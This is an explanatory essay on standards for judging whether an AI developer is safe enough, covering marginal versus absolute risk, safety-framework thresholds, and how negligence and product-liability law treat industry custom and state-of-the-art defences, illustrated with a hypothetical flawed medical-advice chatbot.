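# Judging AI safety against competitors or against absolute thresholds

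## What it means to judge an AI developer safe enough

Every AI system carries some risk, so anyone deciding whether a developer may release one, including the developer itself, a judge or a regulator, needs a test for how much risk is acceptable. The tests in use differ mainly in what they compare the risk with, and they can give different results for the same release. Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot. The developer knows that the chatbot's safeguards (the filters, access controls and other measures that lower a model's risk) tend to weaken in long conversations, and that the chatbot then sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. Competitors already sell chatbots with the same flaw, and a fix would take three months.

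A developer is safe enough by the standard of industry practice if it takes the precautions that developers of similar products usually take. It is safe enough by the standard of reasonable practicability once it has taken every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. It is safe enough by the standard of a fixed limit only if the risk from its system stays below a level set in advance, regardless of what its rivals do or what the precautions cost.

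These standards can lead to very different decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the flawed chatbot would cause ten serious injuries a year and the repaired one would cause two. Under industry practice, the developer can release today because its rivals did. Under reasonable practicability, it must consider that waiting three months would avoid two or three injuries (ignoring, for now, the people who would use a rival's chatbot in the meantime). It must wait unless the burden of the delay is grossly disproportionate to that benefit. Under a fixed limit of one serious injury a year, even the repaired chatbot fails, so the developer cannot release it in three months either.

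These standards have no fixed order from lax to strict. If the fixed limit were raised to twenty injuries a year, it would allow the flawed chatbot's release today, and only reasonable practicability would require the repair. Industry practice would require it too if the rivals had all fixed the flaw last year.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many international product-safety standards are based on, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies it to AI. The definition does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them gives an expected harm, which is the same for one certain death as for a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, though few people would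 treat those alike. A limit can therefore set a maximum probability for each of several levels of severity, with lower maximums for worse outcomes.

Risk managers also distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this distinction as basic to most mature safety-critical industries. AI developers now tend to use "absolute risk" to mean residual risk, the total probability and severity of harm from a system after accounting for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company, which develops the Claude models, to analysing residual risk for each kind of catastrophe it considers. The policy also uses "absolute" for the combined risk from the whole industry's systems, which is a different and larger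 quantity.

Marginal risk is the difference a system makes to risk compared with some baseline, so it means little unless the baseline is stated. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack depends on the best tool an attacker can get, and is 10 in 1,000 with no AI, 13 in 1,000 with last year's models, and 14 in 1,000 with a new model. The new model's marginal risk is then 4 in 1,000 compared with a world without AI and 1 in 1,000 compared with last year's models. It is zero if a competitor already sells something equally useful to attackers. The chance of an attack once the new model is available is 14 in 1,000 whichever baseline is used.

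Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list most of the baselines that developers and evaluators use:

- A world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts here. Its method is to estimate each step of a harmful scenario from historical rates, case studies and expert opinion, as if language models did not exist, and then to work out what the models add. Scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.
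- Models of an earlier date. This can be a fixed year or a moving one ("last year's models"). Anthropic gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of the comparison it has in mind for novel biological and chemical weapons.
- The developer's own previous model, a natural choice when the new release is an upgrade.
- A human doing the same task, or the existing process that the AI would replace. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose this kind of comparison for cases where nobody can establish the true error rate of either, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or never become known.
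- A competitor's model, which several developers now allow themselves to take into account when they set their own safeguards.

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. An evaluator can give two models the same test and see which one helps an attacker more, without knowing how likely an attack is. The comparison also answers a sensible question, whether a release makes anything worse. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends matching the scrutiny to how a release compares with the best closed models, but adds that most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

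*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from baselines that include the riskiest models already on the market, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. The second kind moves as new models are released, so every release can look safe while the total risk climbs. In the cyberattack example, ten successive models that each add 1 in 1,000 would double the original risk, but no release would show a marginal risk above 1 in 1,000. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep". The report also describes drawbacks of a fixed historical baseline. A developer that uses one may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and threats change over the years for reasons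 unrelated to AI.

"Marginal risk" can be measured against any baseline, but Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" more narrowly, which can mislead. It means an argument that Anthropic's own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose, so the baseline is already chosen.

### Thresholds and safety frameworks

A developer that wants to hold itself to a limit has to state the limit in some unit. A risk threshold uses probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause some amount of economic damage must not rise by more than so many percentage points. (That template caps a rise, so it is a risk threshold for marginal risk. One can just as well write a risk threshold for absolute risk.)

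A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI can release a model that reaches this level, but only after putting safeguards of matching strength in place.

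Whether such a capability leads to a death depends on how many people would try to use it, whether they could get the materials, and whether the safeguards would stop them. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds reflect the possibility of harm but tend to neglect these factors, which makes it hard to say how strong the safeguards should be. Risk thresholds account for all of these factors, but they require risk estimates, which are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The developer first decides what risk is acceptable, then models the path from capability to harm to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. From then on, it mostly tests for that capability.

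For example, suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people a year would attempt a certain attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success unaided and a 1 in 10,000 chance with the model's help. The yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000 without the model and 1 in 100 with it. If the limit is 1 in 500, a model that gives this much help has crossed the capability threshold, and its safeguards would have to deny that help to about nine in ten attackers. The hard part is estimating the 100 and the 1 in 10,000, and a developer that gets either wrong by a factor of ten has put its capability threshold in the wrong place.

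Some laws use an even cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues regard this measure as an initial filter for identifying models that need closer examination, not as a test of whether their risk is acceptable.

Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, set out most of these choices in a safety framework. This is a published policy on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. METR, a research group that evaluates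 AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions under which they would halt a deployment.

The frameworks began as voluntary documents and have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Developers still write the frameworks themselves and revise them often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The frameworks also differ on what counts as severe, sometimes within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI,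 2026), to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet the second document's threshold but fall well short of the first's.

Risk thresholds that outsiders can check are still rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders can verify. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit critical of the industry's safety record, reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that five leading developers had fuller frameworks, but complained that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

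### Who judges, and when

A developer uses a framework to judge itself before release. Outsiders judge it at other times and require different proof. In a negligence case, a court judges the developer after someone has been harmed, and the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Strict product liability also applies only after harm, but the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and in principle need not prove that the developer was careless. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt. It judges the developer against existing rules, often requires the developer to supply the evidence, and can penalise a breach that injured nobody. The details vary greatly between countries, and for design faults the line between negligence and strict liability is less clear than this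 summary suggests.

In a negligence case, the developer's knowledge of the chatbot's flaw weighs heavily against it, because it can hardly say that it could not foresee the injury. Williams and colleagues see similar legal exposure for a company that recognises a risk, puts safeguards in place and later weakens them because a competitor's are weaker. In a strict liability case, the court focuses on the chatbot, since advice that poisons someone does the same harm whether or not the developer knew about the flaw. A regulator would first have to find a rule that covers medical advice in long conversations.

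### Consumer AI and frontier AI

The evidence available to any of these judges depends on the kind of harm. Consumer AI has many users, and the harms it produces are fairly frequent but individually limited. If ten of twenty million users are seriously injured in a year, the risk to each user is tiny, at one in two million, but there are still ten cases to examine. The developer can compare its rate with a rival's, if the rival shares its figures. It can also fix the flaw and see whether the number of injuries falls. Counting the injuries is harder than it sounds, because someone has to establish that the AI's advice caused each one and that the person would not have come to the same harm anyway, but the data exist. Such harms also tend to grow with the number of people exposed, as Williams and colleagues point out for bad health advice and for chatbots that assist suicide attempts.

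The harms that safety frameworks address are very large, possibly irreversible, and have mostly never happened, so a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100, the probability of ten quiet years in a row would still be about 90%, compared with 99% if the chance were 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a disaster would therefore barely help to distinguish the two risks, though one is ten times the other, and no frontier model stays on the market that long. Nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on the historical failure rates of components. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers developers give often come from consulting experts. Much of the danger also comes from people who misuse a model on purpose and who, unlike failing components, will adapt to its safeguards.

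The same model can pose both kinds of risk. A developer may sell a chatbot to millions of people while worrying that it could help a few of them build a weapon. It has injury counts for the harm from ordinary use, but little beyond tests, scenarios and expert guesses for the weapon risk.

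## Industry practice as a standard in negligence law

To decide whether an AI developer was negligent, a court must determine what care a reasonable developer would have taken. The obvious evidence is what other developers do. Lawyers call an industry's usual practice "custom", and American and English courts have been deciding for more than a century how much weight to give it.

### The case for following custom

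A big practical advantage of custom is that a firm can find out what it is before anyone gets hurt. An engineer told only to take reasonable care knows little about what that requires, but if she knows which tests five rivals run before a release, she can run the same ones. A court that ignores custom decides what was reasonable after the accident, when everyone knows which precaution would have helped.

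Custom can also reflect knowledge that nobody has written down. If forty shipping lines have towed barges for thirty years and settled on one method, they have probably learned what goes wrong with the alternatives. A judge hears a few days of evidence about one accident, from experts paid by the parties. She does not see the accidents that the usual practice prevented, and she may require a precaution that causes new ones. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every medical question would never give dangerous medical advice, but some of its users would go without advice they needed.

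A court that faults one developer for something all of them do is also arguably unfair to that developer, which bears a cost that its rivals escape until someone sues them.

I think these arguments are strongest when the people at risk are also the customers. Cargo owners can pay more for a careful tug line, so the usual level of care in towing partly reflects what they were willing to pay for, but bystanders have no such choice. The arguments also assume that firms learned their practices from experience, when firms may share a practice only because safety is expensive and nobody has yet made them pay for it.

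### Custom as evidence

The US Supreme Court dealt with the question in a railway case. A brakeman named Behymer climbed onto freight cars in Texas on his conductor's orders to release the brakes. Everyone involved knew that ice covered the roofs. The engine moved the cars to the main track and stopped suddenly, and Behymer fell between them. The railway argued that its liability should depend on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way, but the trial judge told the jury to consider whether the crew had used ordinary care.

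Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1903), in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, approved that instruction and upheld the verdict for Behymer. "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," he wrote, but the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it. Jolts on freight trains are ordinarily no grounds for complaint, but a jury could still find that a crew who knew a man was standing on an icy roof had a duty to stop gently.

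Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, applied the same idea to a precaution that much of an industry had not adopted. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day, and each lost a barge. A government station had been broadcasting forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater, at least three of them after receiving the reports. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received no reports because their only radios were the masters' own sets, which did not work properly.

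No statute required these tugs to carry a receiver, and most owners did not supply one. Hand still held the tugs liable, along with the barges, whose pumps had failed. A good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave crews warnings they could not get any other way. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that no trade may set its own tests.

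Lawyers remember the case for that passage, though Hand did not strictly need it. The trial judge, Coxe, had found against the tugs in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* because radios were customary. One captain had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried them, and Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal. Hand looked at sets supplied by owners, found that only one line supplied them, and said there was no custom at all, since some tugs had radios and some did not. The two courts reached the same result but gave nearly opposite accounts of what the industry did, which counts against the claim that custom is easy to know in advance.

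### The Hand formula

If custom does not settle what is reasonable, courts need another way to decide. Hand made his best-known suggestion fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, in New York Harbor. The barge broke loose with five others and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*'s hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and later made up a story to explain his absence. Hand held that the barge's owner had to bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

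Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into his formula, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an attendant costs $20 a day, and a barge and its cargo are worth $50,000. At a quiet berth, the chance of a loss that an attendant would prevent might be 1 in 10,000 a day. The expected loss is then $5, less than the attendant's wage, so the owner can leave the barge unattended. In a crowded harbour with a storm coming, the chance might be 1 in 500. The expected loss is then $100, so the owner needs someone on board.

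This calculation does not include what other owners do. If every other barge in the harbour were empty during the storm, the expected loss would still be $100. The weak point is P. If the chance in the storm were 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be $10 and the owner could send the attendant home. Courts seldom have figures that good, which is probably one reason custom still influences judges who deny that it binds them. Hand himself left open whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night, and said that custom might control the answer. For catastrophic risks from frontier models, where P is so uncertain, the formula often will not settle the matter by itself.

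### Deference to professionals

English courts have deferred much more to doctors. In 1954 John Bolam fractured both hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without muscle relaxants or manual restraint. His case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, came to trial in 1957. According to *A responsible body of medical men*, a history from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, one psychiatrist called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", while other experts thought the doctor had acted properly. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if another body of opinion disagrees. The jury found for the hospital.

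The Bolam test goes beyond treating custom as evidence. It makes professional opinion a defence, even if most doctors don't share that opinion. *The Rise of "The Bolam Test"* (1995), an article in a Singapore law journal, urged the courts to take back control of what doctors owe their patients.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, limited courts' deference to professional opinion in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor had failed to come when nurses called her to a two-year-old boy with breathing trouble, and he later suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The hospital admitted that she should have come, but argued that she would not have intubated him (put a tube into his airway) anyway, and produced expert evidence that this would have been proper. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical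 analysis, but they expected such cases to be rare. The hospital won, and one consideration was that intubation is invasive and carries its own risks. PolyU, a university in Hong Kong, concludes in its summary of the case that experts must now be ready to give reasons for their opinions and defend them.

Another limit, which may matter more for AI, is that professional opinion does not govern which risks a patient must be told about. The UK Supreme Court established this in *Montgomery* (2015), in which an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor believed that the woman would have asked for a caesarean if told, and thought that this was not in women's interests. The judges treated the size of the risk as a medical question, but held that the patient should decide whether to take it. *McCulloch and others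 v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) confirms that professional opinion still governs diagnosis and treatment, including which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to mention.

A similar distinction could apply to an AI developer. Its engineers may know better than any judge how often a safeguard fails, but that doesn't make them experts on how much risk users, let alone people who have never used the product, should accept.

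### When a whole industry is slow

English courts usually defer less to employers than to doctors, but they let employers rely on common practice within limits. The usual starting point is *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). Stokes, a toolsetter, spent years leaning over oily machines and died of a cancer caused by the oil. The factory's doctor knew of the danger but did not warn the workers or arrange regular examinations. The court held the company liable.

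The judge, Swanwick, said that an employer may follow a recognised and general practice that firms have used for a substantial period in similar circumstances without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. The employer must also keep reasonably up to date, and if it knows more than average about a risk, it may have to take more than average precautions.

*Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984) concerned shipyards, which had been deafening their workers for generations and had mostly treated this as part of the job. The judge, Mustill, thought that an industry may for a time regard a risk as inescapable, and that an employer who goes along with this is not negligent. He said courts should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow". Better knowledge, better technology or a change in social attitudes can end this excuse. Solicitors Journal's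 *Factory fit* notes that employers were liable for failing to provide ear protection against the louder noise levels only from 1963, when the government published guidance for employers.

The rule about better-informed firms can have the unwelcome effect of making a firm that investigates a danger liable earlier than one that never looked. Lord Mance (2011), in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited*, objected to this where a firm had merely taken a stricter view of facts that everyone had, though the court let earlier liability dates stand for two such firms. A developer whose private tests show that its safeguards fail is in a weaker position than those firms, because it has facts that its rivals lack. A developer that refuses to test can still be liable, because under Swanwick's standard an employer is responsible for what it ought to know as well as what it knows.

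### What counts as practice among AI developers

Outside medicine and similar professions, following industry practice gives a developer some evidence of reasonable care but seldom a complete defence. The developer must first show that a practice exists. Swanwick's conditions are a useful checklist for this, and AI developers would struggle to meet most of them.

The widespread use of capability thresholds in safety frameworks is some evidence that AI developers follow a general practice. But two developers can both promise to test for dangerous capabilities and then run tests of very different quality. Developers also keep many details of their safeguards secret, sometimes for the good reason that attackers would use them, and rivals can't copy precautions they don't know about. A lawsuit may eventually force firms to disclose what they were doing, but that is too late to provide the main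 benefit of custom as a standard, which is that firms can know it in advance.

The small number of firms also makes any industry norm fragile. If four of five developers monitor long conversations for dangerous advice, monitoring is the norm. If two of the four stop, their decisions alone make it a minority practice. Norms are much harder to shift in an industry with hundreds of firms.

A "substantial period" is hard to establish when developers revise their frameworks so often and models change about as quickly. "Without mishap" is also hard to establish, because consumer chatbots have had mishaps and, for catastrophic risks, a short clean record is little evidence of safety.

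The absence of a settled practice doesn't necessarily help the developer. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that when some tug owners had found radios necessary, a court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack. By that reasoning, one developer's use of an effective and affordable safeguard could show that the others were too slack. If a rival has already repaired the known flaw in the chatbot's medical advice, an injured user can cite the repair as proof that a fix was feasible. If no rival has, the developer can say that it did what everyone did, but it still has to explain why it released the chatbot before its own fix was ready.

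### Would AI developers get the deference that doctors get?

In much of the United States, malpractice law measures doctors by the customary care of their profession, which protects them far more than the rule for tug owners does. Bryan Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, considers whether people who build AI systems should be treated the same way. He thinks a customary standard suits work that is essential to society and on which competent experts reasonably disagree. In his view, AI is not yet essential, and its methods may converge enough for courts to define ordinary reasonable care. He therefore favours strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would reserve the professional standard for the parts of the work that still depend on discretionary judgement.

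Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would first make AI engineering a profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and they would develop technical standards together and police one another. Doctors who rely on professional opinion belong to a body that can strike them off, and they owe duties to their patients. AI engineers work to their employers' release dates without such a body or such duties, and Sharma's proposal would supply much of what is missing.

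In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) doubts that negligence is enough, however courts define care. A claimant usually has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and nobody may yet know what would work for the most dangerous systems. He wants courts to treat training and deploying such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that a developer could be liable even if it had been careful. I find this convincing for catastrophic risks, but less so for the chatbot, where the missing precaution is obvious.

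### Safety frameworks as evidence of custom

For now, developers have to plan for ordinary negligence law. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey conclude that developers may substantially reduce their exposure to liability by using industry-leading safety practices, but stress that the law is uncertain. Industry-leading practice is a higher standard than usual practice, and *The T.J. Hooper* makes it the more prudent one to aim for.

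Published safety frameworks are the easiest place for a court to look for industry practice. If most of them contain the same precaution, a developer that left it out would need a good reason. A framework can also count against the company that wrote it, because it shows which dangers the company had recognised and which precautions it thought feasible. American courts often let juries hear about a company's internal safety rules, but they generally don't treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself. Treating every breach as negligence would give companies a reason to promise less.

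Frameworks are weaker evidence of what developers do. If the tug owners in 1928 had all published plans to install radios, that would not have made using radios their custom. A court would want test records, release decisions and examples of a safeguard delaying a launch. Most frameworks state conditions for halting a deployment, but a developer that has never faced those conditions has no practice of halting to show a court.

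## State-of-the-art defences in product liability

In a strict liability case the court asks whether the product was defective, so following industry practice helps a developer less than it would in a negligence case. Manufacturers often argue instead that their product was "state of the art". The phrase has three meanings, and each supports a different defence.

A manufacturer that raises a state-of-the-art defence may mean that its product matched industry custom. It may mean that nobody could have built a safer version at a reasonable cost when the product went on sale. Ausness's *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* gives the example of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which had no seat belts, brakes or landing gear, and argues that a liability claim should fail if the safer design was not yet available. Or the manufacturer may mean that nobody could have discovered the danger, given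 the scientific knowledge of the time.

The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* could argue only from custom, because good radio receivers were on sale and the danger of storms was well known. The developer of the flawed chatbot can also argue from feasibility, since its fix is three months away. It cannot claim that the flaw was undiscoverable, because it found the flaw itself.

### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

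The European Directive 85/374, adopted in 1985, made producers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. Article 7(e) provided an exception, known as the development-risks defence, which let a producer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation was insufficient to discover the defect.

A directive takes effect through each member state's laws, and the United Kingdom, then a member, changed the wording. Under its Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued, arguing that the British version turned strict liability into negligence because a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions.

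The judges largely agreed with the Commission about what the directive required. *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (European Court of Justice, 1997) established that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge anywhere, regardless of the practices of the producer's own industry. Courts presume that the producer had this knowledge, even if it did not. The Commission still lost, because it could not point to any British judgment that had misapplied the rule, and British courts had to interpret the Act in line with the directive.

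The one limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible. The court left national judges to decide what counts as accessible, but its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had given a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal as an example of inaccessible knowledge. AI research mostly appears in English and online, so few published findings would be inaccessible to a developer, but a rival's unpublished test results might be. A developer that keeps its safety findings secret may therefore preserve a defence for its competitors, though not for itself.

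### Infected blood and known risks

The most useful precedent for AI is the High Court of Justice's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), in which 114 people claimed compensation for hepatitis C caught from blood transfusions and blood products. The blood service, like everyone in the field, knew that some donations carried the infection. It argued that the defence should still protect it if it had no way to find the infection in a particular bag.

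The judge, Burton, rejected this. He held that once accessible information reveals a risk, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous. The defence covers only unknown risks, so a new kind of fault can qualify only until someone discovers it.

In finding the blood defective, Burton also refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the infection or what that would have cost. He asked only how much safety the public was entitled to expect. Doctors knew about the risk, but patients did not, so the doctors' knowledge did not lower what patients could expect. If the public had known of the risk and accepted it, the blood might not have been defective. Later English judges have been more willing to weigh costs and benefits, so this part of the ruling is less secure than his reading of the defence.

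### Software and continuing control

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. A correction in May 2026 changed the cutoff for products from 9 to 8 December, because neither directive would otherwise have covered products released on 9 December.

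Software now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The European Union's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, add that courts should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. They also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer might argue that bad medical advice from a chatbot is only information. The claimant would probably reply that the defect lies in the software that generates the advice. This seems the better reading, since the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage when it runs.

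Article 11 keeps the development-risks defence but extends the relevant period. The old defence depended on what anyone could have known when the producer put the product into circulation. The new one also covers the time the product is under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has control until it shuts the chatbot down.

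Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January. In June, researchers publish a previously unknown flaw in its safeguards, and in September the chatbot injures someone because of that flaw. Under the old rule, the developer has a defence because nobody could have found the defect in January. Under the new rule, the developer probably loses that defence because of the June paper. Some doubt remains because Article 11 refers to the moment of release "or" the period of control, so a developer could argue that ignorance at either time is enough. But that reading would make the change almost pointless, and the recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control.

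A manufacturer can normally also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. This defence no longer applies if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A substantial modification, including one caused by an AI system's continuous learning, counts as a new release, so a big enough update could bring an existing chatbot under the new rules.

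Member states may remove the defence. A state that already does so can keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exceptions to the defence must cover specific categories of product, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A government could try to remove the defence for medical chatbots, for instance. The same failure could then make a developer liable in one member state but not in another.

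Article 11 contains no defence for following industry practice. Even obeying the law is a defence only if the legal requirement caused the defect.

### Feasible alternatives in American law

American courts pay more attention to whether the manufacturer could have made the product safer. Product liability there is mostly state law, and judges often consult the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(b) of its Restatement (Third) on products, adopted in 1997, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* calls this requirement the most notable and controversial feature of the institute's work.

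In its commentary on the section, the institute acknowledges the confusion over "state of the art". It allows a manufacturer to use industry practice as evidence that a safer design was not practicable, and a plaintiff will find it hard to win if the manufacturer's design was the safest in use. But this evidence is not decisive, because an expert can persuade a jury that a safer design was practicable even if no manufacturer had adopted it.

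States differ in how far they follow the institute. Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half have dropped or restricted the older consumer-expectations test and prefer to weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, much as the Hand formula weighs precautions against expected losses. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to adopt the Restatement (Third) in 2014, and *A World After Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2017) describes how evidence of industry standards has caused particular difficulty there.

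The Texas Supreme Court's *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980) is the standard case on the difference between custom and feasibility. In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's fishing boat hit a submerged stump and threw him into the water. The motor kept running, the boat circled back, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out.

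The kill switch was a simple idea, and racing boats had used homemade versions for 30 years. The inventor Horton began work on a commercial one in November 1972 but kept it secret until he got a patent in 1974. Bailey's boat went on sale in March 1973. The seller's witnesses said nobody could buy a kill switch then, and the jury did not find the boat defective. An appeal court thought this evidence was only about how careful the seller had been, which is irrelevant in strict liability.

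The Supreme Court restored the verdict. It distinguished custom, which is what an industry does, from the state of the art, which is the technological environment, including scientific knowledge, cost and the practical difficulty of putting an idea to use. A claimant's strongest evidence that a safer design was feasible is that the defendant or someone else was already using it. The defendant may answer that the design was not yet available, would have cost too much or would have made the product less useful. The court added that juries consider such evidence along with everything else, and that it is not a defence in itself.

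Industry custom can affect which safety technology is available. Kill switches were probably hard to buy in 1973 partly because boat makers had not asked for them. A court that accepts their absence from the market as evidence of the state of the art can therefore excuse an industry's lack of interest in safety. The problem is worse for AI, where developers build most of the safeguards themselves.

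### Dangers that nobody could have known

American courts have also disagreed about whether manufacturers are liable for dangers that science could not yet detect. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers who had handled asbestos since the 1930s sued its makers for failing to warn them. The companies replied that until the 1960s nobody could have known that insulation products were dangerous to the workers who handled them. New Jersey's Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true, but still struck out the defence.

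The court preferred spreading the cost of injuries among everyone who makes and buys products to leaving it with the victims. It also observed that knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so a defence of ignorance rewards companies that do less of it. It doubted that juries could work out what scientists might have discovered decades earlier if they had run the right tests.

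In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), two years after its asbestos ruling, the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated. Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because her father, a doctor, had given her an antibiotic between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child. The judges held that a drug company must warn of dangers that it knew about or should have known about from reasonably obtainable information. They pointed out that a warning about an unknowable danger gives people no information. They confined the asbestos ruling to its own circumstances, where it survives, and New Jersey courts were still restating it in 2020.

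The company still had to face a new trial. The court put the burden of proving ignorance on the manufacturer, which is the expert and often does its own testing. Complaints from doctors or consumers can be enough to give it knowledge of a danger, even without a controlled study. Lederle had proposed a warning to the Food and Drug Administration in November 1962 but kept selling this drug without one until December 1963. The agency had doubted that the evidence covered this drug, but the judges did not accept the agency's hesitation as an excuse. They also held that a manufacturer that learns of a danger after a sale may have to warn people who already have the product.

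The incentive argument in the asbestos ruling applies strongly to AI, because a few developers do much of the safety research on their own models and largely decide what anyone could know about them. *Feldman* partly addresses this argument by requiring companies to look for information, but the victim still bears the loss when a diligent search would have found nothing.

### Is an unexplained AI failure undiscoverable?

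Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular harmful answer, and they cannot list in advance every input that would produce one. Whether this makes the defect undiscoverable depends mainly on how specifically a court describes it.

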